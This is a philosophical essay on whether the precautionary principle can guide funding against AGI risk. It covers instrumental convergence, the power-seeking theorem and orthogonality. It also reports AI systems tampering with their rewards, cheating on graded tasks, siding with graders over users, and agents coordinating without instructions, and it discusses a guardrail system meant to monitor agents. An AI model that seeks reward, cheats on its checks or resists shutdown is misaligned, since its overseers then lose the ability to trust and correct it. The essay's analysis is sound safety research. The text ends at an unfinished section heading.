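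The Rio text is easy to satisfy. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, cite critics who noticed that people can take no precautions and still conform to it, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. Bouchard could agree that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing a cost-effective measure, and add that nobody knows whether any measure against AGI is cost-effective. The Wingspread text does require measures, but Turner and Hartzell complain that it doesn't specify who must pay for them, what counts as a threat, or how much precaution is too much.

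According to the philosopher Neil Manson, every version of the precautionary principle has three parts. The *damage condition* specifies the harm, the *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the *remedy* specifies what they should then do. Different ways of filling in these parts produce very different principles. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives one version that bans any activity that might do irreversible harm. Another version applies only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then requires only a substitute, if one is feasible. For AGI, most people would accept human extinction as the damage, so the dispute is mainly about the knowledge condition and the remedy.

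### How the principle can demand and forbid the same measure

The weakest knowledge condition is bare possibility, which means only that nothing anyone knows rules the harm out. Manson called the version that combines bare possibility with catastrophic harm the *catastrophe principle*. For a funder with an open list of theories, it leads to a contradiction:

1. The principle demands a measure if a catastrophe might follow from not taking it, and forbids a measure if a catastrophe might follow from taking it.
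2. For every measure, there is a possible theory of AGI under which taking it leads to catastrophe, and another under which not taking it does.
3. Therefore the principle both demands and forbids every measure.

Doing nothing counts as a measure here, so the funder can't escape by keeping the money. Paying for basic science is no escape either.

Premise 2 is hard to deny if a theory only has to be possible, because anyone can make up the two theories it requires. But the number of theories matters less than Bouchard's first premise suggests. Two theories per measure are enough, so twenty could paralyse a funder with ten options. An unlimited list guarantees that the two theories exist for every measure, but the problem comes from admitting theories that have nothing in their favour.

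Manson's objection resembles a well-known reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. Critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid harm. Bouchard's suggestion that an alignment technique might make a benevolent AGI murderous has the same form. It describes a possible world in which the precaution causes the disaster, but gives no reason to think the actual world is like that.

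The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar charge against strong versions of the precautionary principle in general. Every regulation carries some possible risk, and so does every failure to regulate, so a rule against all possible risks forbids both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer for asbestos, because people can look at what happened when governments ignored early warnings. There is no such record for AGI, and if every theory counts merely because it is possible, nobody can show that the dangers on one side are greater.

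### Realistic possibilities

Most defenders of precaution therefore require a *realistic possibility*, one that existing knowledge supports well enough to count in a decision, even without a probability. Lawyers have a similar rule that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, think it would be absurd to take precautions against the 1 in 19 billion lifetime cancer risk from certain food additives.

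Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, agrees that people have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, but finds it difficult to set a principled threshold for how plausible a scenario must be. If the threshold is too low, the precautionary principle covers fantasies, and Turner and Hartzell note that if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the cases of scientific uncertainty it was introduced to address.

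A threshold also doesn't settle what to do when several realistic possibilities conflict. In Hansson's example, a lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the lake will live only if it is treated, others think it will recover anyway, and others think it will die anyway. All three opinions are realistic, so a threshold that excludes fantasies rules out none of them. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Hansson considers this the precautionary choice. Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret, which favours treatment because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

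Hansson concludes that people must judge the possible harms of a precaution as strictly as the harms it is supposed to prevent. Steel proposes a similar test called *consistency*, which a precaution passes if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it doesn't also recommend against it. Steel's second requirement, *efficiency*, is that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. Together, the two make up Steel's account of *proportionality*, the idea that the strength of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat.

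Steel also rejects passing the test by ignoring side effects. The philosopher Per Sandin had suggested that giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and that the evolution of resistant bacteria is irrelevant in that context. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore plausible and significant harms when making a decision. His reply also applies to a funder who wants to call a grant precautionary without asking whether it might speed up the arrival of AGI.

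Consistency causes trouble for Bouchard too. If the bare possibility of a murderous AGI is enough to reject a grant for alignment, then the bare possibility that a discovery about the brain leads to a dangerous design is enough to reject a grant for neuroscience. Suppose she asks instead for a plausible mechanism and some evidence. Then the murderous AGI no longer counts against alignment research until somebody supplies them. (Some ways that safety work could backfire do have evidence behind them.)

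### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when precaution clearly makes sense and maximin is the right rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four conditions: people know little or nothing about the likelihoods, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes considered are realistic. Buying insurance is an everyday example.

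A funder worried about AGI meets some of these conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and the likelihoods are unknown under Bouchard's second premise. But the minimum has to be acceptable too, and no grant guarantees that people will survive. A worldwide ban on AGI might guarantee survival if everybody obeyed it, but no funder can bring one about, and many people care a great deal about what they would gain from AGI. Gardiner's conditions therefore don't support using maximin to choose between grants.

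Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are of limited use, because they describe decisions so easy that many other rules agree with maximin, and so give little guidance on which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* also disputes Gardiner's proposal, and argues that no single rule or formula captures what people do when they take precautions. Still, the condition that outcomes must be realistic is useful without the others.

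### Doubtful estimates of a small risk

The simplest threshold would be a probability, but people may not trust the estimate of it. Carter and Peterson imagine an estimate that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, with only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion. The less people trust the estimate, the safer the substance seems, which is clearly wrong.

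Setting separate limits for the risk and for confidence in the estimate doesn't work well either. Suppose people may ignore a risk below one in a million if they are at least 95% confident in the estimate. They could then ignore a risk estimated at just under one in a million with 95% confidence, but would have to take precautions against one estimated at one in a trillion with 94.9% confidence.

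A defender of precaution can answer that people should first settle on a particular harm, such as the worst rise in sea level that the evidence makes realistic. If the evidence for that harm turns out to be poor, the harm is indeed less realistic, and multiplying gives a sensible result. This is right when the doubtful estimate is part of a case for danger. Carter and Peterson's estimate is a case for safety, and there the multiplication leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong. If the chance of cancer would then be 1 in 1,000, the full sum is

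0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00099

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the reassuring estimate is mistaken.

The same calculation applies to a company that puts the chance of losing control of its AI at one in a billion. If there is a 5% chance that the company misunderstands how its machine works, the risk depends almost entirely on how the machine would behave in that case. Nobody has a well-founded number for that, so a funder needs a way to judge whether a possibility is realistic without starting from a precise probability.

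### Applying the threshold to three theories of AGI

David Resnik, another defender of precaution, separates plausibility from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks for scientific arguments that a threat is credible, based on such things as precedent, analogy, and coherence with existing knowledge. A threat can meet this standard even if people think it almost certainly won't happen.

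Whether a threat is credible probably can't be fully separated from how likely it is, because evidence that makes it credible also bears on its likelihood, if only by showing that one in a trillion is too low. Someone who holds the strongest form of Bouchard's second premise, that nobody can defend even a rough range of probabilities for any theory, will therefore find it hard to call one theory realistic and another a fantasy. People who accept rough judgements can make that distinction on at least three grounds: whether somebody has stated a mechanism by which the design would produce general intelligence, whether parts of the design already work, and whether it fits with established science.

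Scaling does well on all three. Further training has already made models more capable, and the best ones complete programming tasks that take an expert hours. Critics have good reasons to doubt that further scaling will be enough, but nothing in established science rules it out.

Whole brain emulation has an even clearer mechanism, since human brains produce general intelligence and a sufficiently faithful copy should too. The theory is weaker on demonstrations. The wiring map of the fruit fly's brain covers about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, and a map still has to be turned into a working emulation. Whole brain emulation is a realistic possibility for the next century but not for the next five years, so a funder should set a time frame before deciding whether any possibility is realistic.

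Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory is harder to judge. It has a stated mechanism, voting among cortical columns, and starts from a real feature of the brain's anatomy. Existing software implements some of these ideas but can do hardly any of the intellectual work that defines AGI. The theory deserves a place on the list, though it would be hard to justify an expensive safety programme that helps only if Hawkins is right.

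These tests favor well-funded theories, because demonstrations cost money. Scaling has far more demonstrations than its rivals partly because companies have spent far more on it. A funder should treat a working demonstration as strong support for a theory, but should not treat the lack of one as a reason to drop it.

Passing the tests shows only that a design might lead to AGI. Carter and Peterson stress that the knowledge condition is about the connection between an activity and the damage, so a funder also needs some reason to think that the resulting AGI would be dangerous and that the proposed remedy would help.

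### An appeal to precaution by AI researchers

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has applied the precautionary principle to AGI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues warn against building AI agents that plan and pursue goals across almost every task people do. They argue that the principle is meant for catastrophic risks of "extreme severity and unknown likelihood", and note that people have applied it to dangerous research in biology and to geoengineering.

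Their knowledge condition is less clear than it seems, because they give three different kinds of support for the threat. They first mention scenarios in which people irreversibly lose control of AI agents, and note that there is no proof these scenarios are impossible. Relying on that alone would amount to Manson's catastrophe principle, which would count equally against their own proposal, since nobody has proved that the proposal can't be misused.

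The second kind of support is much better. Bengio and colleagues describe how the loss of control could happen. An agent might pursue a badly specified goal in a way its makers never intended. It might learn a goal that fits everything it saw in training but leads to different behaviour later. Or it might seize control of the mechanism that rewards it, and then have a reason to protect itself and acquire resources so that the rewards continue. They report that a leading AI developer has observed a model try unsuccessfully to tamper with its own rewards. Because the mechanism is stated and has been partly demonstrated, loss of control counts as a realistic possibility under any sensible threshold.

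They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligent AI, including human extinction, above 10%. These estimates are hard to reconcile with "unknown likelihood". Under ordinary expected value reasoning, a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of spending, so a funder who trusts that figure hardly needs a special principle. Funders who doubt it can drop the surveys and rely on the mechanisms.

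The mechanisms apply to agents that learn from rewards or by imitating people. These include the agents that scaling would produce and probably Sutton's, but it is not clear that the mechanisms apply to a brain emulation. The case for precaution therefore covers several theories on the list, but not all of them, and not an unlimited number.

Bengio and colleagues propose a general remedy, which is to evaluate risks carefully before taking them, and a specific one, a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks it if the risk is too high. Because the guardrail would assess the action rather than the agent's inner workings, it might work with agents of several designs, provided that builders install it and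 it can predict the action's consequences. A funder has to apply the consistency test here too, especially because the researchers also want to use Scientist AI to help build superintelligent systems more safely.

### Many small possibilities

Applying a threshold to each theory separately is seriously flawed because the theories below it may be likely when taken together. If a funder ignores every theory with a credence under 0.01, it will ignore 200 theories with a credence of 0.002 each, although the chance that one of them is true is 0.4.

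*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) describes a similar problem at a leaking nuclear plant. A repair team can use either of two methods. The first would kill the team if the plant is in one particular state, and the second would kill it in any of several other states, each less likely than that one. A rule that compares only the most likely fatal state for each method selects the second, even when its fatal states are more likely in total. If the first method has one fatal state with a 10% probability and the second has eight with a 5% probability each, the rule selects a 40% chance of killing the team over a 10% chance.

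The solution is to add up the probabilities of all the states in which an option has the same result before applying the threshold. The funder would then consider the total probability that an AGI of *some* design causes a catastrophe that a given measure would prevent. Theories too improbable to matter separately count towards this total, as does the catch-all for theories nobody has listed.

The catch-all can't pass the same tests as a stated theory, because it has no mechanism and nobody can demonstrate it. Its support comes from precedent, including Stanford's cases of scientists who missed a theory that others later accepted. Surprises have also mattered for safety. Boyer-Kassem cites writers who think precaution is most important when people don't know the possible outcomes. One of their examples is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer. Companies began selling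 CFCs around 1930, but chemists did not describe how these gases could destroy ozone until 1974, so a strict demand for a stated mechanism would have excluded a real threat for more than forty years.

The catch-all theory, that artificial general intelligence will be built in some way nobody has listed, can be a realistic possibility, but it is a poor guide to remedies. A government that expects a new disease can add hospital beds and train people to trace infections, but it can't order a vaccine for a virus nobody has seen. Likewise, nobody can design a technique for correcting the goals of a machine whose workings are unknown. Pascal's problem returns here, because for any proposed technique, it is as easy to imagine an unlisted design on which it does harm as one on which it helps.

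Turner and Hartzell distinguish several kinds of precautionary measure: not doing the risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and repairing the damage. They ask how anyone could know which measure is most effective without some understanding of what causes the harm. Making harm less likely while the activity continues usually requires the most understanding. Stopping requires less, because people can halt a project without knowing exactly how it could go wrong. Emergency plans also require less, because they depend mostly on facts about people and institutions, such as who has the authority to shut off a building's electricity.

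Someone could still invent an unlisted theory under which an emergency plan causes a catastrophe. But people have ordinary reasons, which don't depend on how the AI is designed, to expect that the plan would help more often than it would hurt. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows how such a comparison can work, using the example of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. A decision maker might judge that such a radical and novel intervention makes some unforeseen disaster more likely, without being able to say by how much, but that the lower chance of a climate catastrophe more than makes up for this. A funder can similarly judge that an emergency plan is less likely to produce an unforeseen disaster than a powerful new AI that polices other AIs.

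Bouchard is therefore right about remedies designed for a particular machine. If the true theory is not on the list, precaution gives a funder no reason to pay for them. It can still give a reason to pay for measures that don't depend on the design, and the realistic theories on the list can justify their own remedies.

### The formal charge of incoherence

Some critics think the precautionary principle fails whatever threshold it uses. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems meant to show that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. The more powerful theorem, as Boyer-Kassem explains it, starts from the modest rule that if two options might lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one that is sufficiently less likely to do so. The rule doesn't apply to outcomes with a negligible chance of happening.

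Peterson combines the rule with the condition that a small enough loss of ordinary benefits can exactly balance some worthwhile reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose a fast programme for building AGI has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of curing most diseases, while a slow one has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a lower chance of the cures. Under the trade-off condition, the two programmes could be equally good if the slow one's chance of the cures were, say, 70%. But if 2% is sufficiently more than 1%, the precautionary rule requires people to prefer the slow programme, which would then be both better than the fast one and exactly as good.

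Peterson's proof also requires people to rank all their options, and never to prefer one option to another that is at least as good in every state. Boyer-Kassem mainly objects to the trade-off condition. Someone who takes precautions because nothing could compensate for a catastrophe would never accept that condition, so its conflict with precaution is unsurprising. Boyer-Kassem also argues that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, which people often don't have when precaution matters most.

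Stewart proves a version that avoids much of this criticism. It requires only one pair of options in which the riskier is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. People don't have to rank all their options or find an exact balance between benefits and catastrophes, and the list of outcomes can be vague and provisional. The contradiction is then almost obvious, since nobody can always refuse a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe and also sometimes accept it. A defender of the rule has to refuse every time. That seems too strict for most funders, who would presumably accept a somewhat higher risk if the benefits were enormous.

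These theorems apply to versions of the principle under which people choose between options by comparing how likely each is to lead to catastrophe. They don't affect the Rio text, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, or the part of the Wingspread text that puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Stefánsson adds that results of this kind don't apply under complete ignorance, when people can't compare likelihoods at all. Someone who accepts Bouchard's second premise in its strongest form therefore avoids the theorems, but has no way to set a threshold and is left with the catastrophe principle.

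Stefánsson also examines a rule under which people may ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold, and finds that someone who follows it can't safely evaluate policies one at a time. They would have to consider together every decision they will ever make. For example, if the threshold is 0.01 and each of three grants adds 0.004 to the chance of catastrophe, each grant is below the threshold, but their total of 0.012 is above it. Hansson likewise warns that caution in each separate decision may add up to a lack of caution overall. A foundation that approves grants one by one should sometimes assess their combined risk.

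Stewart suggests that the conflict may arise because people try to make trade-offs and take precautions in the same step. They could instead apply E-admissibility first, which keeps every option that is best for some credence in their range, and then choose cautiously among those options. In the earlier example of four grants, if the range is 0.2 to 0.7 and the remaining credence is split equally, the first step eliminates D, the grant to another cause. Maximin then picks B, the measures not tied to a design. A funder who allows any split of the remaining credence can't eliminate D and would choose it in the second step.

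## Dangers argued to hold for any design

Measures that aren't tied to a design are worth funding only if AGI would be dangerous under several designs. According to Bouchard's third premise, a funder can't know whether AGI meets this condition, because the danger depends on which theory of AGI is true. Three well-known arguments are meant to avoid this problem, starting from what is useful to almost any agent with a goal, from the possibility that a very capable system has bad goals, and from the ease of copying software. All three depend on some assumptions about design, but much weaker ones than a theory of AGI.

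### Reasons to stay on and gain resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that intelligent agents with very different goals would probably pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for so many goals. He listed survival, acquiring resources, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

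The argument requires a system that has goals about the future and keeps them for a long time. The system must also plan, choosing actions by predicting their consequences, including those of shutdown. Both are assumptions about design. Resources must also be worth the trouble of getting, which depends on how powerful the system is and how well people guard them. The system must also have no stronger motive against taking them, such as an aversion to disobeying people.

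The definition of AGI guarantees some ability to plan, since a machine couldn't do nearly all intellectual work without it. Builders may not have to design this ability in. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes agents that developed structured, planning-like behaviour through trial and error, without being given a world model or a separate memory. But the definition doesn't imply that an AGI would have lasting goals, because a machine could make long-term plans for someone else without wanting the outcome itself, as an accountant can when planning a client's finances over thirty years.

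### The power-seeking theorem

Critics, including LeCun, have suggested that people expect machines to seek power only because they picture them as human. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replied in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a mathematical result that assumes nothing about human instincts.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to a switch that turns it off for good, and the other leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. A *reward function* gives each of these four final states a number. The robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the final state matters. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 4 in six of these, so in the other 18 the robot does best by avoiding the switch. With nine rooms, it does best by avoiding the switch in 90% of assignments.

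Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. Roughly, suppose the set of final states one action can lead to contains a copy of the set another action can lead to. Then for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by "most reward functions". Shutdown is often a single state with no way out, while staying on leaves many states within reach, so most reward functions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour not moving straight into a ghost, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

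The theorem is about power because the researchers define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [best achievable total reward from s − reward for s itself]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

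These results assume a perfect agent in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares as much about the distant future as about the present. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either of two directions, even though one leads to more options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to imperfect agents, provided that their shortfall is small compared with the difference in power between the two actions. But nobody has shown that a trained neural network comes that close to perfect.

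### What the theorem leaves open

The most serious objection is that builders won't choose an AGI's goals at random. They want a system that people can switch off, and will try to train one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice. A funder therefore can't use their count as the probability that an AGI resists shutdown. The count does suggest that builders who ignore shutdown shouldn't expect to get a cooperative machine by luck.

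The theorem applies to other final states as well as shutdown. By the same count, the robot tends not to stay forever in any particular room, because each room is the best final state in only a quarter of the assignments. Shutdown matters more than the rooms because people may need to use it. A robot that wants a tidy room could also tidy it and then let people switch it off, since under the theorem it has a reason to avoid shutdown only while it has something left to do.

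The robot's world also has no people in it. One agent can gain power without everyone else losing it, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others. They conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they haven't proved it.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He didn't find a bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

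Gallow's results are compatible with the theorem, which also concerns keeping choices open. But taking resources from people who resist can be a gamble, because it might give the agent many more choices or get it shut down. The bias against leaving things to chance can therefore make the agent less likely to try. The bias towards power is more worrying in a system so capable that trying would carry little risk.

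### Staying on, in three designs

The part of the argument that requires lasting goals fits language model agents poorly. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, describes training as strengthening whatever patterns of thought lead to reward. Some of these patterns work like motivations, but a motivation can be as trivial as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. A model can have thousands of such motivations without any coherent long-term goal.

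An experiment at Anthropic supports this picture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training tasks they could find, and the resulting model cheated often and inventively. But it still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when the researchers told it that a grader would score the results and made the grader clearly visible. A system whose goals change this much with the setting is less likely to pursue one plan across many settings.

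An agent with no permanent goals can still take steps that nobody asked for, because a long task serves as its goal for as long as it works. According to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves without instructions in June 2026, although they had no tool for communicating.

LeCun's world-model planner fits the argument much better because it plans towards explicit objectives. If those objectives concern the distant future, all the reasons Omohundro described apply to it. The argument weakens if the planner plans only a few minutes ahead, or if its builders manage to give it an objective that makes it accept shutdown.

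Whatever its other goals, an emulated human brain would probably want to survive, because people do. It could plan for decades. But most people don't try to gain as much power as possible. They have many modest wants, get tired of striving, and feel bound by promises and affection. An emulation would presumably inherit these limits, at least until someone edited it or it spent a very long time in conditions no human has lived in. So the conclusion about survival holds for emulations, but the one about unlimited resources is doubtful.

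### High ability without good goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The usual argument is that intelligence helps an agent learn what is true and how to get what it wants, but that knowledge doesn't determine what to want. Some philosophers disagree, because they think a sufficiently rational agent would discover what is morally right and be motivated to do it. Even if they are right, an AGI might not be that rational, since it only has to do intellectual work as well as people, many of whom do such work well without being morally good.

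As a claim about what is possible, the thesis requires almost no assumptions about design. For the same reason, it can't justify much spending, because a bare possibility of bad goals is no better a reason to spend than the bare possibilities that leave Manson's catastrophe principle unable to guide action. A funder needs some account of how a capable system would get the wrong goals, and that account depends on facts about how people build the system.

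A system that learns from reward can learn a different goal from the one intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a video game agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The agent was skilled, but its goal only happened to match the intended one during training. A language model's training can go wrong in a similar way. Hindustan Times explains that if a program checks only the final answer, training reinforces cheating to reach it as much as reaching it honestly.

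How often this produces a cheating model varies greatly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while models from several other companies, including Nvidia and Moonshot, had rates in double figures. All these models come from roughly the same theory of AGI. A funder who learned that the theory is true would therefore still be unsure how dangerous the resulting AGI would be, because a lot depends on the details of training.

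Language models may also be a partial exception to the independence of ability and goals, because they learn about human values from the same text as everything else. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began giving immoral advice on unrelated subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten, some safety researchers found this encouraging, because it suggested that a little good training might likewise make a model good in general. The later result with Claude counts against relying on this. The bad behaviour there stayed mostly within graded tasks, so good behaviour might also stay within the tasks used to train it.

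In LeCun's design, ability and goals are separate almost by construction. A builder could replace the objectives without changing the world model, and the planner would then use the same knowledge of people for something else. In Shapira's interview with him, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes says he expects the next generation of AI to be less friendly than today's Claude seems to be.

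An emulation would get its goals from the scanned brain, so the builders wouldn't have to specify them. That removes the most obvious way to get inhuman goals. But brilliant people have done terrible things, so it would matter a great deal whom the builders scanned and what they did to the emulation afterwards.

### Copies, speed and concentrated power

If AGI is software, its owner can copy a trained system in minutes and run as many copies as the available hardware allows. By contrast, each new surgeon takes more than a decade to train. The copies may also work faster than people. Running at ten times human speed, 10,000 copies would do about 274 years of round-the-clock human work in a day.

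Such a workforce could change who holds power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders or leave. A small group in control of enough AGI might need far fewer of these people. This danger doesn't require the AGI to have bad goals. The argument is stronger for an AGI that does whatever its owner wants, even though the first two arguments wouldn't apply to such a system.

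The argument assumes that people can copy the system exactly, that it is cheap to run, that the copies obey whoever controls them, and that few people control them. The first two assumptions are about design. Nearly any AGI that runs on ordinary digital computers could be copied exactly, including most designs that nobody has thought of yet, but a machine whose knowledge was inseparable from its particular physical parts could not.

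Today's language models are very expensive to train but much cheaper to run, so a company that can train one can usually run many copies. A world-model planner might cost more to run if it has to simulate many possible futures before each action. If a system kept learning after its release, as Sutton proposes, its copies would gradually become more different from each other. The first human brain emulation might need an enormous computer and run slower than a living brain, in which case hardly anyone could run a copy, even though the file would be easy to copy. Emulations might also refuse to work for their owner, as people do.

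Bouchard has a good objection to the last assumption. She imagined humanoid robots in 2050 that cost about as much as a used car, run free software and obey whoever bought them. Owning one would give a billionaire little advantage over a cashier, just as both can own the same phone today. She then imagined expensive robots that obey only their manufacturers, who keep them for themselves. That would concentrate power, but she thinks nobody can know which future is more likely.

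This is a reason to doubt predictions about power, but it doesn't support premise 3. The robots in her two futures could have exactly the same kind of mind. What differs is their price, their software licences and whom they obey, and a complete theory of AGI would say little about most of that. People can also influence these things by law and contract without knowing how the robot thinks. (Cheap AGI for everyone would have dangers of its own, since some of the buyers would be criminals.)

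### What varied training favours

A more recent claim covers all systems trained by reinforcement learning, and only those, so it is narrower than these general arguments but broader than findings about a single model. Teun van der Weij and colleagues made it in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood also took part. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

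A related paper shows how a trait can spread even though nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, the equation is

change in a trait's share = covariance(trait, reward) / average reward

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and that these get an average reward of 0.6 while the others get 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

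Researchers trained a very simple simulated system in which the reward depended on an answer's quality and not on whether the answer showed a particular trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no answer showed the trait at the start, it couldn't spread.

Training on varied tasks can favour a general tendency to seek reward, because a habit that suits one task grows stronger only when the system practises that task. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times weaker than any task-specific habit, and each of 20 rounds of training doubles the strength of every pattern that helped. With a single task, both patterns double 20 times, so reward-seeking is still 10,000 times weaker at the end. With four tasks and five rounds on each, every task-specific habit doubles five times while reward-seeking doubles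 20 times. Its strength relative to each habit grows by a factor of 2^15, or 32,768, so it ends up about three times as strong.

Real training is much messier than this. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues studied a real model, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, but the experiment compared versions from earlier and later in training, so it didn't test whether variety was the cause.

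A system that seeks reward differs from Omohundro's chess robot. In the classic case, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it, the system wants only a high reward on its current task. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that separate copies would generally share no goal, and that many could be satisfied with modest resources. People could defend against such systems more easily than against ones that patiently work towards a shared aim. Redwood still expects an enormous risk of losing control if reward-seekers become vastly more capable than people.

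The prediction covers today's language models and probably Sutton's agents. It doesn't cover a planner like LeCun's, whose builders set its objectives directly, or a newly scanned brain. But an owner who edited brain emulations and kept only the most productive copies would be selecting for traits in much the same way.

### How much of premise 3 survives

Bouchard is right that the danger depends on design. None of the arguments here shows that every AGI would be dangerous, and most of them would not apply to a system that planned only a short way ahead, had no lasting goals, and was too expensive to run in large numbers. But the danger depends on a few features that several designs share: how long the system keeps its goals, how far ahead it plans, whether people train it by reward, and how much each copy costs to run. A funder can have a view on these features without knowing which theory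 is true.

A funder can also have good reason to support work on a danger that only some theories share. Paul Christiano made this point in 2016 about AGI built with methods much like those already known. Morgan S (2026), in *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later*, quotes him as saying that it is unreasonable to call useful work impossible until people know more about what powerful AI will look like. If AGI of a familiar kind is plausible, people may already know enough about it to study how it could go wrong. If the credence that AGI will be built with current methods is at least 0.18, the lower end of the range suggested earlier, work on a danger specific to those methods could deserve substantial funding even if every other design were harmless.

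Premise 3 still holds mainly for the size of the danger. The arguments show that loss of control is a realistic possibility for language model agents and world-model planners, and that concentration of power is a realistic possibility for almost any AGI that is cheap to copy and run. They don't show whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%. A funder can say little about an unlisted design except that it would probably be software and would be able to plan. That is enough reason to take misuse by its owners seriously, but it is weak evidence about the system's own goals.

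## When a precaution might do harm

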